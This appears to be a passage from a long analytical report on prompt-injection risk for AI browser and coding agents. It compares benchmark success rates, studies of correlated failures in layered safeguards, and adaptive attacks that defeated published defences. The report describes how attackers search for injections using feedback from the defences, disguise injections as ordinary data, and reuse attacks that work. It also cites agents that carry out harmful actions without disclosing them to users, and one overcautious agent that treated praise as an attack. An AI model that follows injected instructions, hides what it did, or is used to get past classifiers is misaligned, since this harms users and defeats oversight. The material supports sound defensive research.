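Three points on a curve can't show whether the resistant cases are immune or just difficult. If they are just difficult, the success rate will keep rising beyond 100 attempts. Commenting on the ART results, Anthropic wrote that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

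### The later benchmark and the comparison between vendors

Anthropic has since retired ART because its models had been scoring at or near the maximum. It now reports results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and desktop control, and 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan's red-teamers found and that transferred well between models. All the attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. IPI scores aren't directly comparable with ART scores because IPI allows the attacker up to 15 attempts rather than ART's 100 and includes no jailbreaks.

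Opus 5's rate on this benchmark was 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15, below the roughly 3% that the formula predicts for 15 attempts. One weak scenario out of 28 would be enough to produce roughly these rates. The gap was wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, compared with a predicted 38%.

| Developer | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 2.0% |
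| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's account of Anthropic's chart, and the other figures come from the Opus 5 system card. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. If they do, the comparison makes the other companies' models look more resistant to attack than they would without safeguards. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because the red-teamers had attacked it while developing the attacks.

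A different set of attacks can reverse the models' ranking. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The large gap between the Claude models and the others on the IPI benchmark is harder to attribute to the choice of attacks, but that benchmark compares models, not browser products.

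### What attackers gain by reusing an attack

The formula treats every attempt as independent. The best evidence on what attackers do instead comes from the public competition that Gray Swan used to build the IPI benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in that competition. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply to the user. The organisers set 41 scenarios and excluded four trial ones from the final success rates.

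Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios and every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would have broken it in about 30, so successes clustered here too. But for every model, the number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended.

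The 0.5% is the success rate while people are still searching for an attack that works. Once they find one, it works far more often. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks against the models they had originally beaten, the success rate for the Claude and GPT models was at least 50%. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A single participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

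This strongly supports the critics' point that an average rate doesn't describe the risk. But the conditions favored attackers, who could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Most of the models ran without extended thinking, and the study didn't test a browser product with an action classifier. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though they also consider low rates a meaningful risk when agents read thousands of outside inputs a day.

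Anthropic argues that real attackers have a harder time because they don't know the target's set-up and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That is true of attempts made on a victim, but an attacker can also buy a subscription, practise on a private copy of the product and send the victim only the version that works. The vendor might notice the practice sessions, and it can train against an attack once it has seen one. How much the attacker gains from reusing a working attack depends on how long the vendor takes to respond, and users have nothing to report if the attack leaves no trace in the agent's reply.

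### What a result of zero can show

In the July tests, nobody broke Opus 5 in auto mode in any of 129 browser scenarios. The true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, all 129 attacks would fail about one time in 20, because (1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05. When no attack succeeds, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of scenarios, so a tester would need about 3,000 scenarios without a break to lower it to 0.1%.

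Each scenario in that test allowed ten attempts, so the 2.3% is an upper limit on the share of scenarios an attacker could break within ten attempts. Successes cluster by scenario, so treating all 1,290 attempts as independent trials would give an upper limit that is too low, 0.23% per attempt.

The bound for coding agents is looser. For the August announcement, Anthropic hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Some of the tasks involved a browser, but both agents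 used a connection that Trajectory Labs had written, so the tests didn't cover the safeguards in either company's own extension.

These bounds account only for chance variation, and they hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs and the red-teamers behind Anthropic's browser test both developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. Attacks written for auto mode would be of a different kind, so the bounds don't limit their success rate.

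### A million encounters

Suppose a vendor's agents encounter a million injections in a year, all as strong as the ones in Anthropic's test. If 0.3% succeed, the rate Anthropic reported in August for Fable 5 with the probes and classifier running, attackers would hijack 3,000 sessions. If 100,000 users encountered ten injections each and the risk were the same for everyone, each user would have about a 3% chance of at least one hijack during the year.

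The figure of a million encounters is hypothetical, and the number of hijacks scales with it, so a thousand encounters would produce three. Most injections on the open web are probably cruder than a professional's, which would lower the total, but reuse of successful attacks would raise it. If 10,000 of the million encounters were copies of one attack that worked half the time, those copies alone would cause 5,000 hijacks, more than the average rate would produce across all million encounters.

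The risk also depends on how severe the hijacks are. Anthropic found that all the successes behind the 0.3% were in low-severity scenarios, as in its September test. If that held in real use, the 3,000 hijacks might amount to a nuisance. The IPI results are a reason for caution, because every scenario there involves irreversible harm and attacks on Opus 5 still occasionally worked. Those attacks were on the model without its safeguards, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's finding, but they do suggest that the model's training alone doesn't limit attackers to minor harm.

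### Whether people do any better

The best reply to Willison is that nobody holds people to a standard of 100%. Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money every day, and companies still let their staff use email. Anthropic made the comparison when it announced the pilot, writing that browser agents face injections "just as people encounter phishing attempts in their inboxes", but only to explain the threat. Using the comparison to defend the product would require a measure of how often people fall for phishing, ideally from a test in which users and agents read the same hostile emails.

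Anthropic has published a similar study for coding. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode had allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

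Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The study is good evidence against relying on manual approval but weaker evidence about phishing, because the testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they were supervising an agent, not judging a stranger's message. Claude Code users can be more demanding about bigger decisions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

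Even a reliable figure for people would leave two gaps in the comparison. First, every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one customer's agent will probably work on many others, whereas two employees may react differently to the same phishing email. Second, the agent's risk partly adds to the user's own, because someone who delegates half an inbox can still fall for a phishing email in the other half. Delegation makes that person safer only if the agent handles its share of the hostile messages better than the person would have, including those with hidden text that could never have fooled a human.

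### What each side has to assume

Willison's 2025 position depended on the premise that even one successful attack is too many, which is a judgement about acceptable risk that no test can confirm. His 2026 position requires only that a capable attacker will eventually beat the current safeguards and that some of the resulting damage will be irreversible. Gray Swan has tested the first of these premises on models and found that attackers clearly benefit from persisting and reusing attacks. Anthropic's published tests of browser use in auto mode don't settle whether the premise holds there.

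The case for release depends on hijacks being rare, mild and no worse than what users would suffer anyway. Anthropic has measured the success rate per attack and reported that the successful attacks were mild. The coding study is the nearest thing to a human baseline. The evidence doesn't show how many injections customers' agents actually encounter, or how good those injections are. The same 0.3% success rate could mean three hijacks a year or 3,000, depending on how many injections there are. Anthropic could at least count the alarms its probes raise, but it hasn't published such a count alongside its success rates.

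## Whether the layers fail independently

Vendors stack safeguards because they expect an attack that beats one to fail against the next. Anthropic writes of its probe and action classifier that "the two layers compound". An injection has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to an action that the classifier accepts. The classifier in Claude Code never reads the injected text. The second layer may still add very little if both tend to miss the same attacks.

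### The formula for two layers

If two layers' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%. The general formula adds a term for correlation. If one layer misses a share p1 of attacks and the other misses a share p2, the joint miss rate, meaning the share that both let through, is:

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The correlation between the layers' misses, ρ, is 0 if a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% + ρ × 9%, which is 1% when ρ is 0 and 10% when ρ is 1.

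| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Chance that the second layer misses an attack that beat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still catches 90% of all attacks, but only 45% of those that got past the first layer.

Correlation between layers matters more when each layer misses few attacks. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, the joint miss rate is 0.01% with no correlation and about 0.5%, or 50 times as high, at a correlation of 0.5. A vendor that multiplied two low miss rates without checking for correlation could badly underestimate how many attacks get past both layers.

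Layers can fail together without sharing any flaw, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose a fifth of all attacks are subtle, and two layers each catch every obvious attack but independently miss half of the subtle ones. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss the same 5%, which is five times the 1% you would get by multiplying their miss rates.

### Yang's test of rules and AI judges

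*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of whether safeguards for agents fail independently. Yang ran five layers over the same 1,119 proposed agent actions, including shell commands and changes to databases and cloud services. The correct response was to block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules, each looking for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and return a verdict. Three were Claude models and one was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

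| Pair | Missed alone | Missed together, predicted | Missed together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43. The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges but for none of the four pairings of a judge with the rules. Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, its misses overlapped with those of the Claude and OpenAI judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with one another.

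Yang summarises each stack as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. The formula is:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent layer would have added. The rules and the judge came to about 2.1, slightly more than two independent layers. Two layers that overlapped completely would score 1 if their miss rates were equal, and somewhat more if they weren't.

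Some verdicts were harder to score because a layer could also send an action to a human for review. The table counts a review as a catch, which gives the GPT-5.5 judge a miss rate of 1.4%, compared with 9.8% if reviews count as misses. On the stricter basis, all four judges together missed 19 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the rules combined with any single judge missed between 7 and 14. Browser agents raise the same problem. Claude in Chrome may respond to a suspected attack by asking the user, and whether that stops the attack depends on the user's answer.

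A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which lowered that layer's miss rate by a fifth. But when Yang combined the rule layer with any three of the judges, the new rules stopped nothing more, because those judges already caught every action the new rules did.

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The test found no correlation between their failures, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. The rules also did much worse on dangerous actions from areas they had not been written for, such as cloud identity and software supply chains, where they missed 52.9% of 87 actions. Even if the two layers fail independently, rules that weak would still let through about half of what the judges miss. Yang also tested the layers on another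 research team's collection of risky code, and every layer missed most cases. On that collection, the failures of the rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap.

The larger limitation is that no attacker adapted to these layers. Someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them, then revise it until a judge also accepted it. Yang therefore warns against treating a score near 2 as protection from an attacker who looks for cases both layers miss.

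The judges fail together partly because some actions are hard for all of them. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to such actions, depending on the measure of difficulty, and could not determine the cause of the rest. Yang cites a 1985 paper by Eckhardt and Lee, which showed that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately developed programs fail on the same ones.

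### Three meanings of failing together

The claim that safeguards fail together can mean at least three things, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, define separately. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to forward a user's confidential mail, and both a probe and an action classifier stand in the way. A tester could ask:

- whether the attacker can achieve this goal against each layer on its own, using a different email for each
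- whether the same email gets past both layers
- how often the attacker succeeds against the complete product, with every layer running and time to revise the email.

The correlation formula applies to a single email that both layers judge, as in Yang's test. A customer faces an attacker working against the complete product. How the layers perform on a single email doesn't determine how the product performs against such an attacker, or the reverse, and neither can be worked out from tests in which the attacker targets each layer separately. For example, one email might beat the probe and another might beat the classifier, while no email beats both. When layers run in sequence, earlier ones can also change what later ones receive, so the complete product may behave differently from its parts.

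Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on a stack of seven safeguards. They tested small, older chatbot models with single messages meant to elicit harmful answers, so their numbers don't carry over to browser agents. The safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the overlap in their failures arose because some harmful requests easily got past the underlying model regardless of the safeguards around it. The test did not detect more overlap between any two safeguards than between repeated runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Where there was enough data to compare, the full stack let through more attacks than expected from the safeguards' separate results.

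A second layer helps whenever it blocks something that the first lets through, even if their misses are correlated. In Yang's test, the second judge cut the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. Correlated misses make it wrong to multiply the layers' miss rates, but they don't justify removing a layer.

The benefit of halving the miss rate depends on the attacker. If most injections are crude and their writers don't revise them, halving the miss rate roughly halves the number of hijacks. It helps much less against someone who keeps searching until an injection gets past both layers and then sends it to thousands of people. Correlated failures make that search easier, because an injection that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the other.

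### Stacking defences against prompt injection

Extra layers can also stop the agent from doing its job. A harmless action has to pass every layer that could block it, so false alarms add up. Two layers that each block 5% of harmless actions would together block almost 10% if their errors were independent, and 5% if they blocked the same actions. So although overlap between layers weakens protection, it also means fewer interruptions for users.

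Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*. They tested 13 published defences against prompt injection, singly and in stacks of up to four. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked with simulated bank, travel, office and Slack accounts from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each configuration went through the same 40 ordinary runs and 240 runs with a fixed attack.

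| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Two layers: markers around outside content, and a restricted set of tools | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| Four layers: markers, two content cleaners and an action checker | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The two-layer stack eliminated nearly all successful attacks and only slightly reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. With twice as many runs, the reduction looked somewhat larger: the agent completed 70.0% of tasks, compared with 78.8% without defences. The four-layer stack allowed no successful attacks, but this is much less impressive because the agent completed only two of 40 tasks, and an agent that can do so little has few opportunities to follow an attacker's instructions.

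Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the four-layer stack's 38 failures to interactions between layers. One layer might rewrite or remove text that another needed, or several restrictions that were harmless alone might together stop the task. In a test of one such pair, the layer that marks untrusted text added its marker to a file's ID number, and the agent then asked for a file that did not exist. Fixing one handoff between layers in the stack raised its completion rate from 5% to 35% without letting any attacks through. The 5% rate was partly specific to the model, since the unrepaired stack completed about half of the tasks on two other models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

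The study also gives attack success rates for some layers alone and in pairs, on the same attacks. The "predicted" column below assumes that each layer removes the same proportion of successful attacks in a pair as it does alone. For example, a cleaner that lowers the rate from 13.3% to 9.2% leaves 69% of successful attacks, so the predicted rate for the cleaner plus another layer is 69% of the other layer's rate alone.

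| Pair | Success rate with each alone | With both, predicted | With both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two content cleaners | 9.2% and 8.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Markers and restricted tools | 11.2% and 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| A content cleaner and an action checker | 9.2% and 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The two cleaners do similar jobs, and together they did no better than either one alone. Markers and restricted tools work in different ways, and together they did considerably better than predicted. This is consistent with Yang's finding that layers of different kinds overlap less. However, three pairs are too few to establish a rule, and these rates also include any effects the layers have on each other.

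The cleaner and the action checker most closely match a browser agent's probe and action classifier. The cleaner handles what the agent reads, and the checker compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's task. But their result is almost no evidence of whether they fail independently. A rate of 0.8% is two successes in 240 runs, and 0.4% is one. Complete overlap would have left two successes and independence would have left one or two, so chance could easily explain the difference.

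The low attack success rates rose when Chen and colleagues wrote new attacks for particular stacks, taking account of every layer and the order in which they ran. These attacks succeeded in 8 of 100 runs against the two-layer stack and 8 of 100 against the four-layer one. Without defences, the same attacks succeeded in 18 and 14 runs respectively, so both stacks still helped. But the four-layer stack showed no advantage to make up for the tasks it had broken. The stacks may not be equally strong, because they faced different attacks and the counts are small.

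### The probe and the action classifier

In Claude in Chrome, the probe and the action classifier are both trained models, but the probe checks what the agent has read, while the classifier mainly checks what it is about to do. Yang's judges were all given the same text, so their errors probably overlap more than those of the probe and classifier. For example, the probe may miss an email whose wording is unlike anything in its training data, but the classifier could still catch the resulting action if it plainly doesn't match the user's request.

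Attacks that resemble the user's own task are the most likely to beat both a probe and a classifier. Chen and colleagues also had an AI model search for attacks on three of their stacks, with up to five attempts per task, and it beat every stack at least once. Many of the injections it found looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details or an updated contact link, and contained no obvious command for a probe to detect. If the user has asked the agent to pay a bill or update a contact, the resulting action may also look legitimate to a classifier.

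Training could create another overlap, between the probe and the model it protects. Anthropic uses its library of successful attacks both to train later models and to improve the deployed safeguards, so a kind of attack missing from the library may be new to both the model and the probe. The older probes' poor result with Opus 4.5 on the red-teamers' attacks is consistent with this overlap, but also with the probes missing most of the new attacks, including those the model resisted without help. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the probes' own miss rate, which Anthropic did not give.

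In a Claude Code test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, but no miss rate is available for the browser. As an illustration, a probe might miss 10% of the same attempts. Both would miss about 0.6% of the attempts if their misses were independent, and 5.7% if the probe missed everything the classifier did. Anthropic has published nothing that shows where in that range its own classifier and probe would fall.

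The same test shows that adding a check can make layered safeguards less strict. The classifier's quick filter missed 1.8% of the attempts on its own. The full classifier blocks an action only if both the filter and a slower second step flag it. Adding the second step raised the miss rate to 5.7% but lowered false alarms on Anthropic employees' real work from 8.5% to 0.4%.

Giving the two layers different inputs makes accidental joint failures less likely, but it may also let a deliberate attacker work on them separately. The probe depends mostly on an injection's wording, and the classifier mostly on the action requested. Suppose one wording in 100 gets past the probe and one version of the action in 100 gets past the classifier. An attacker who could only test complete attacks at random would need about 10,000 tries. One who could tell which layer had blocked an attempt, and could change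 the wording and the action separately, would need about 200. Real attackers have less freedom, because the action still has to achieve their goal. But Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence.

A fixed rule in the software might complement these two layers better than a third classifier, as long as it covered the attack. Site permissions don't cover the forwarded email, since the user has already approved the mailbox. A rule that required the user's approval before any message left the mailbox would apply however the attacker had worded the injection, but it would stop the attack only if the user refused.

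### What a vendor would have to publish

To show whether its layers fail together, a vendor would have to report, for the same set of attacks, whether the model followed each injection, whether the probe flagged it and whether the classifier blocked the resulting action. When the model ignores an attack, there is no harmful action for the classifier to judge, so the tester would have to supply the action the attacker wanted, much as Yang did by treating the agent as already hijacked. Results for the model with only the probe, and with only the classifier, would then show whether the layers work as well in the product as they do separately. The set would need attacks that beat at least one layer fairly often, and some written to target all the layers together.

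Anthropic's browser results up to September 2026 don't include this breakdown for any current model, and a joint rate of zero can't substitute for it. In July, attacks succeeded against the unprotected Opus 5 in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, so the safeguards probably had something to stop in only those 11. If the probe and the classifier each missed 10% of attacks, and each scenario counted as one attack, together they would stop all 11 about 90% of the time with independent misses, 54% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, and 31% of the time with complete overlap. A perfect score is therefore unsurprising in all three cases.

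OpenAI and Google have published less. When VentureBeat compared safety documents, neither company's included an attack success rate for a browser agent, either overall or for each layer.

Anthropic has published enough data to calculate a joint miss rate in one related case, its study of people approving dangerous coding commands. The two layers were a human tester and auto mode, which judged the same commands. The testers alone missed 86.4% and auto mode alone missed 11%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 9.5%. Judging by the counts, both missed roughly 110 of 1,053 commands, or 10.4%, so their misses were only weakly correlated (about 0.09). The testers refused only about six of the roughly 116 commands that auto mode missed, mainly because they approved most of the dangerous commands.

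## Outside experiments with attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% for most of the twelve, although the original tests of most of them had found rates near zero. Those tests had mostly used static attack sets or weak automated attacks that took no account of the defence, whereas the retest used attacks built to beat each one. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference, and the research team includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

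### Twelve defences retested

Three of the defences only change the model's instructions, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Three train the model on known attacks. Four are separate detectors that scan text, much as Anthropic's probe does. The other two use a hidden check. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls.

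The main attack on agents was an automated search. An AI model writes a candidate injection, the defended agent reads it, and another model scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal. The search keeps the best candidates and rewrites them using that feedback, with up to 800 tries per scenario. These are the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AgentDojo benchmark:

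| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
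| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, but the search got past them most of the time. PIGuard resisted the search best, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. When the search succeeded, it usually took only a few dozen tries.

The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show how fixed tests can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without these defences, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection. Anthropic's zeros in auto mode are stronger evidence than the zeros here, because its red-teamers wrote much harder attacks than AgentDojo's template.

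Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, the best participant who tried them all succeeded on 75%, and the participants together succeeded on all of them. Individual submissions rarely worked. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on, only 0.4% succeeded, a rate that would make the defense look strong if reported alone.

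The paper's standard for a fair test is the usual one in computer security. Attackers should know how the defence works, have plenty of computing power, and include skilled people as well as software. A defence that survives such a test has withstood a serious effort to break it, but it hasn't been proved sound. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026, AdaptiveVPI and BrowseSafe++, cite the paper and include attackers that revise their injections. Anthropic's September 2026 browser test, which replayed old attacks, would not meet the standard.

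This standard is arguably harsher than real life, because the search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a criminal attacking Claude in Chrome would not. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors still stop unsophisticated attackers. They also tested the twelve defences one at a time. They write that combining guardrails did not stop their attacks, but their main results don't measure a vendor's layered safeguards. They did not test designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against those designs.

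### Adaptive attacks on web agents

AgentDojo's agents work through tool calls and never see a web page. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to agents that view web pages. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, released that November, has 360 attack pages built on screenshots of ten real websites, including Amazon, Walmart and the BBC. Each page shows a routine-looking pop-up, such as a sign-in notice or a request to allow notifications. Clicking its button starts a file download or opens a fake login or permission page. The destination appears only in the page's code, so a defence that uses only the screenshot can't detect where the click leads.

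Half the pages test a browser-use agent, which receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields. The other half test a computer-use agent, which receives only the screenshot. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each hijack got:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts with that page.
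- **Compromise:** the agent requests the file, types into the login form or grants the permission.

The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but could not see its code or weights. It had up to ten rounds to reword the pop-up and adjust the background, with feedback from the defence after each. Zhang and colleagues then ran the chosen page three more times. The table gives compromise rates for some of the defences, along with the averages across all 11 defences for the browser-use agent and all 10 for the computer-use agent.

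| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not tested | 92.0% | Not tested |
| WARD-2B (page detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (action checker) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense (worked examples) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
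| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

SnapGuard seemed to be the only real success until the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders in the browser-use agent's screenshots pushed most pages below the threshold. SnapGuard had therefore been reacting mainly to how pages looked. The attacker received SnapGuard's measurements after each try and could change the background, which was presumably enough to get most pages past the check.

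DeAction most resembles Claude in Chrome's action classifier because it compares each proposed action with the user's task. Adapting barely helped attackers against DeAction on the browser-use agent, which fits the idea that rewording an injection does little to disguise the action. But on the computer-use agent, adapting raised the compromise rate by 27 points. DeAction also reads the screenshot, as Claude in Chrome's check can, so an attacker's wording can influence it directly. On harmless pages, DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 browser-use runs.

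Some defences failed even before the attacker adapted. WARD-2B stopped every compromise on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the malicious task, but almost none on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages. Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards also did worse when the red-teamers' attacks replaced the older ones.

### What it cost to stop the pop-ups

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, and the compromise rate fell to 0% for both agents. To measure false alarms, they replaced the attacks with legitimate notices in the same pop-ups. The original detector had flagged 1.1% of these, while the retrained one flagged 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. The retrained detector also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from the older benchmark, where the original had flagged none.

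The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. A user whose agent met ten harmless ones a day would get roughly four to eight false alarms, and would probably switch the detector off. The 0% was also measured on the fixed pages, the kind the detector had trained on, so it doesn't show how well the retrained version would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

AdaptiveVPI is good evidence that these defences are weak, but it doesn't test the combined safeguards of a commercial product. Attacks on the undefended agents succeeded about nine times in ten, so nearly all the protection had to come from the defences, and each was tested alone. Claude in Chrome's mandatory consent prompts should interrupt two of the three attack types, the fake logins and the permission pages. A stronger model might also close the pop-up used in the third. But switching between small models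 didn't help much. Pages that had compromised Qwen3-VL-8B also compromised Gemma-4-12B-it and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 84% to 95% of runs on average.

### Six thousand failed emails

Attackers did much worse against a stronger model in the public email challenge that Willison discussed in June. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes how Irarrázaval gave an assistant called Fiu an email address, posted it on a forum popular with programmers, and invited people to extract the contents of a secrets file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a security prompt of about 15 lines. In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails, including fake support tickets, compliance audits and messages in several languages. The total later reached 6,000 emails, and nobody got the secret.

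This result matters because thousands of people attacked a widely used model with very little added protection, and all of them failed. But few of them could adapt. Irarrázaval writes that most attempts were single messages, with little of the back-and-forth that would let an attacker test the agent's limits. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once.

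Fiu also had unusually good reason to suspect an attack. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, and after a few hundred attacks it began skipping messages that looked like injections. Irarrázaval restarted it several times. By contrast, a browser agent working through someone's inbox might receive one planted email among hundreds of ordinary ones. Fiu's instructions also named the file to protect and told it not to run commands from emails, whereas an agent that handles meeting requests has to act on what strangers write.

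The challenge didn't measure false alarms either. When someone congratulated Fiu on its popularity, it replied that the praise could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. That caution did no harm in a contest, but it would be tiresome in an assistant. All 6,000 emails also had the same goal and targeted the same configuration. Since successful attacks cluster in particular scenarios, thousands of failed attacks in one scenario are little evidence about the others.

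*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a similar result for browser tasks. Hand-written attacks based on published techniques failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in all 140 multi-step runs that were counted. In separate tests, Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its general instructions told it to follow notices on the page, so the resistance came from training. An automated attacker that tried random strings of text also failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five tries per case and cost about $10. Saban warns that a stronger automated attacker might succeed.

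Anthropic's red-teamers, who were stronger human attackers, had already beaten Sonnet 4.6 in 23.6% of attempts, even with safeguards on. The tasks and the agent software differed, but the quality of the attacks probably explains most of the gap. Resistance to attacks in the browser also did not carry over to coding. In the worst cases, malicious instruction files written by hand fooled Sonnet 4.6 in 40 of 40 coding runs and GPT-5.4 in 79 of 100.

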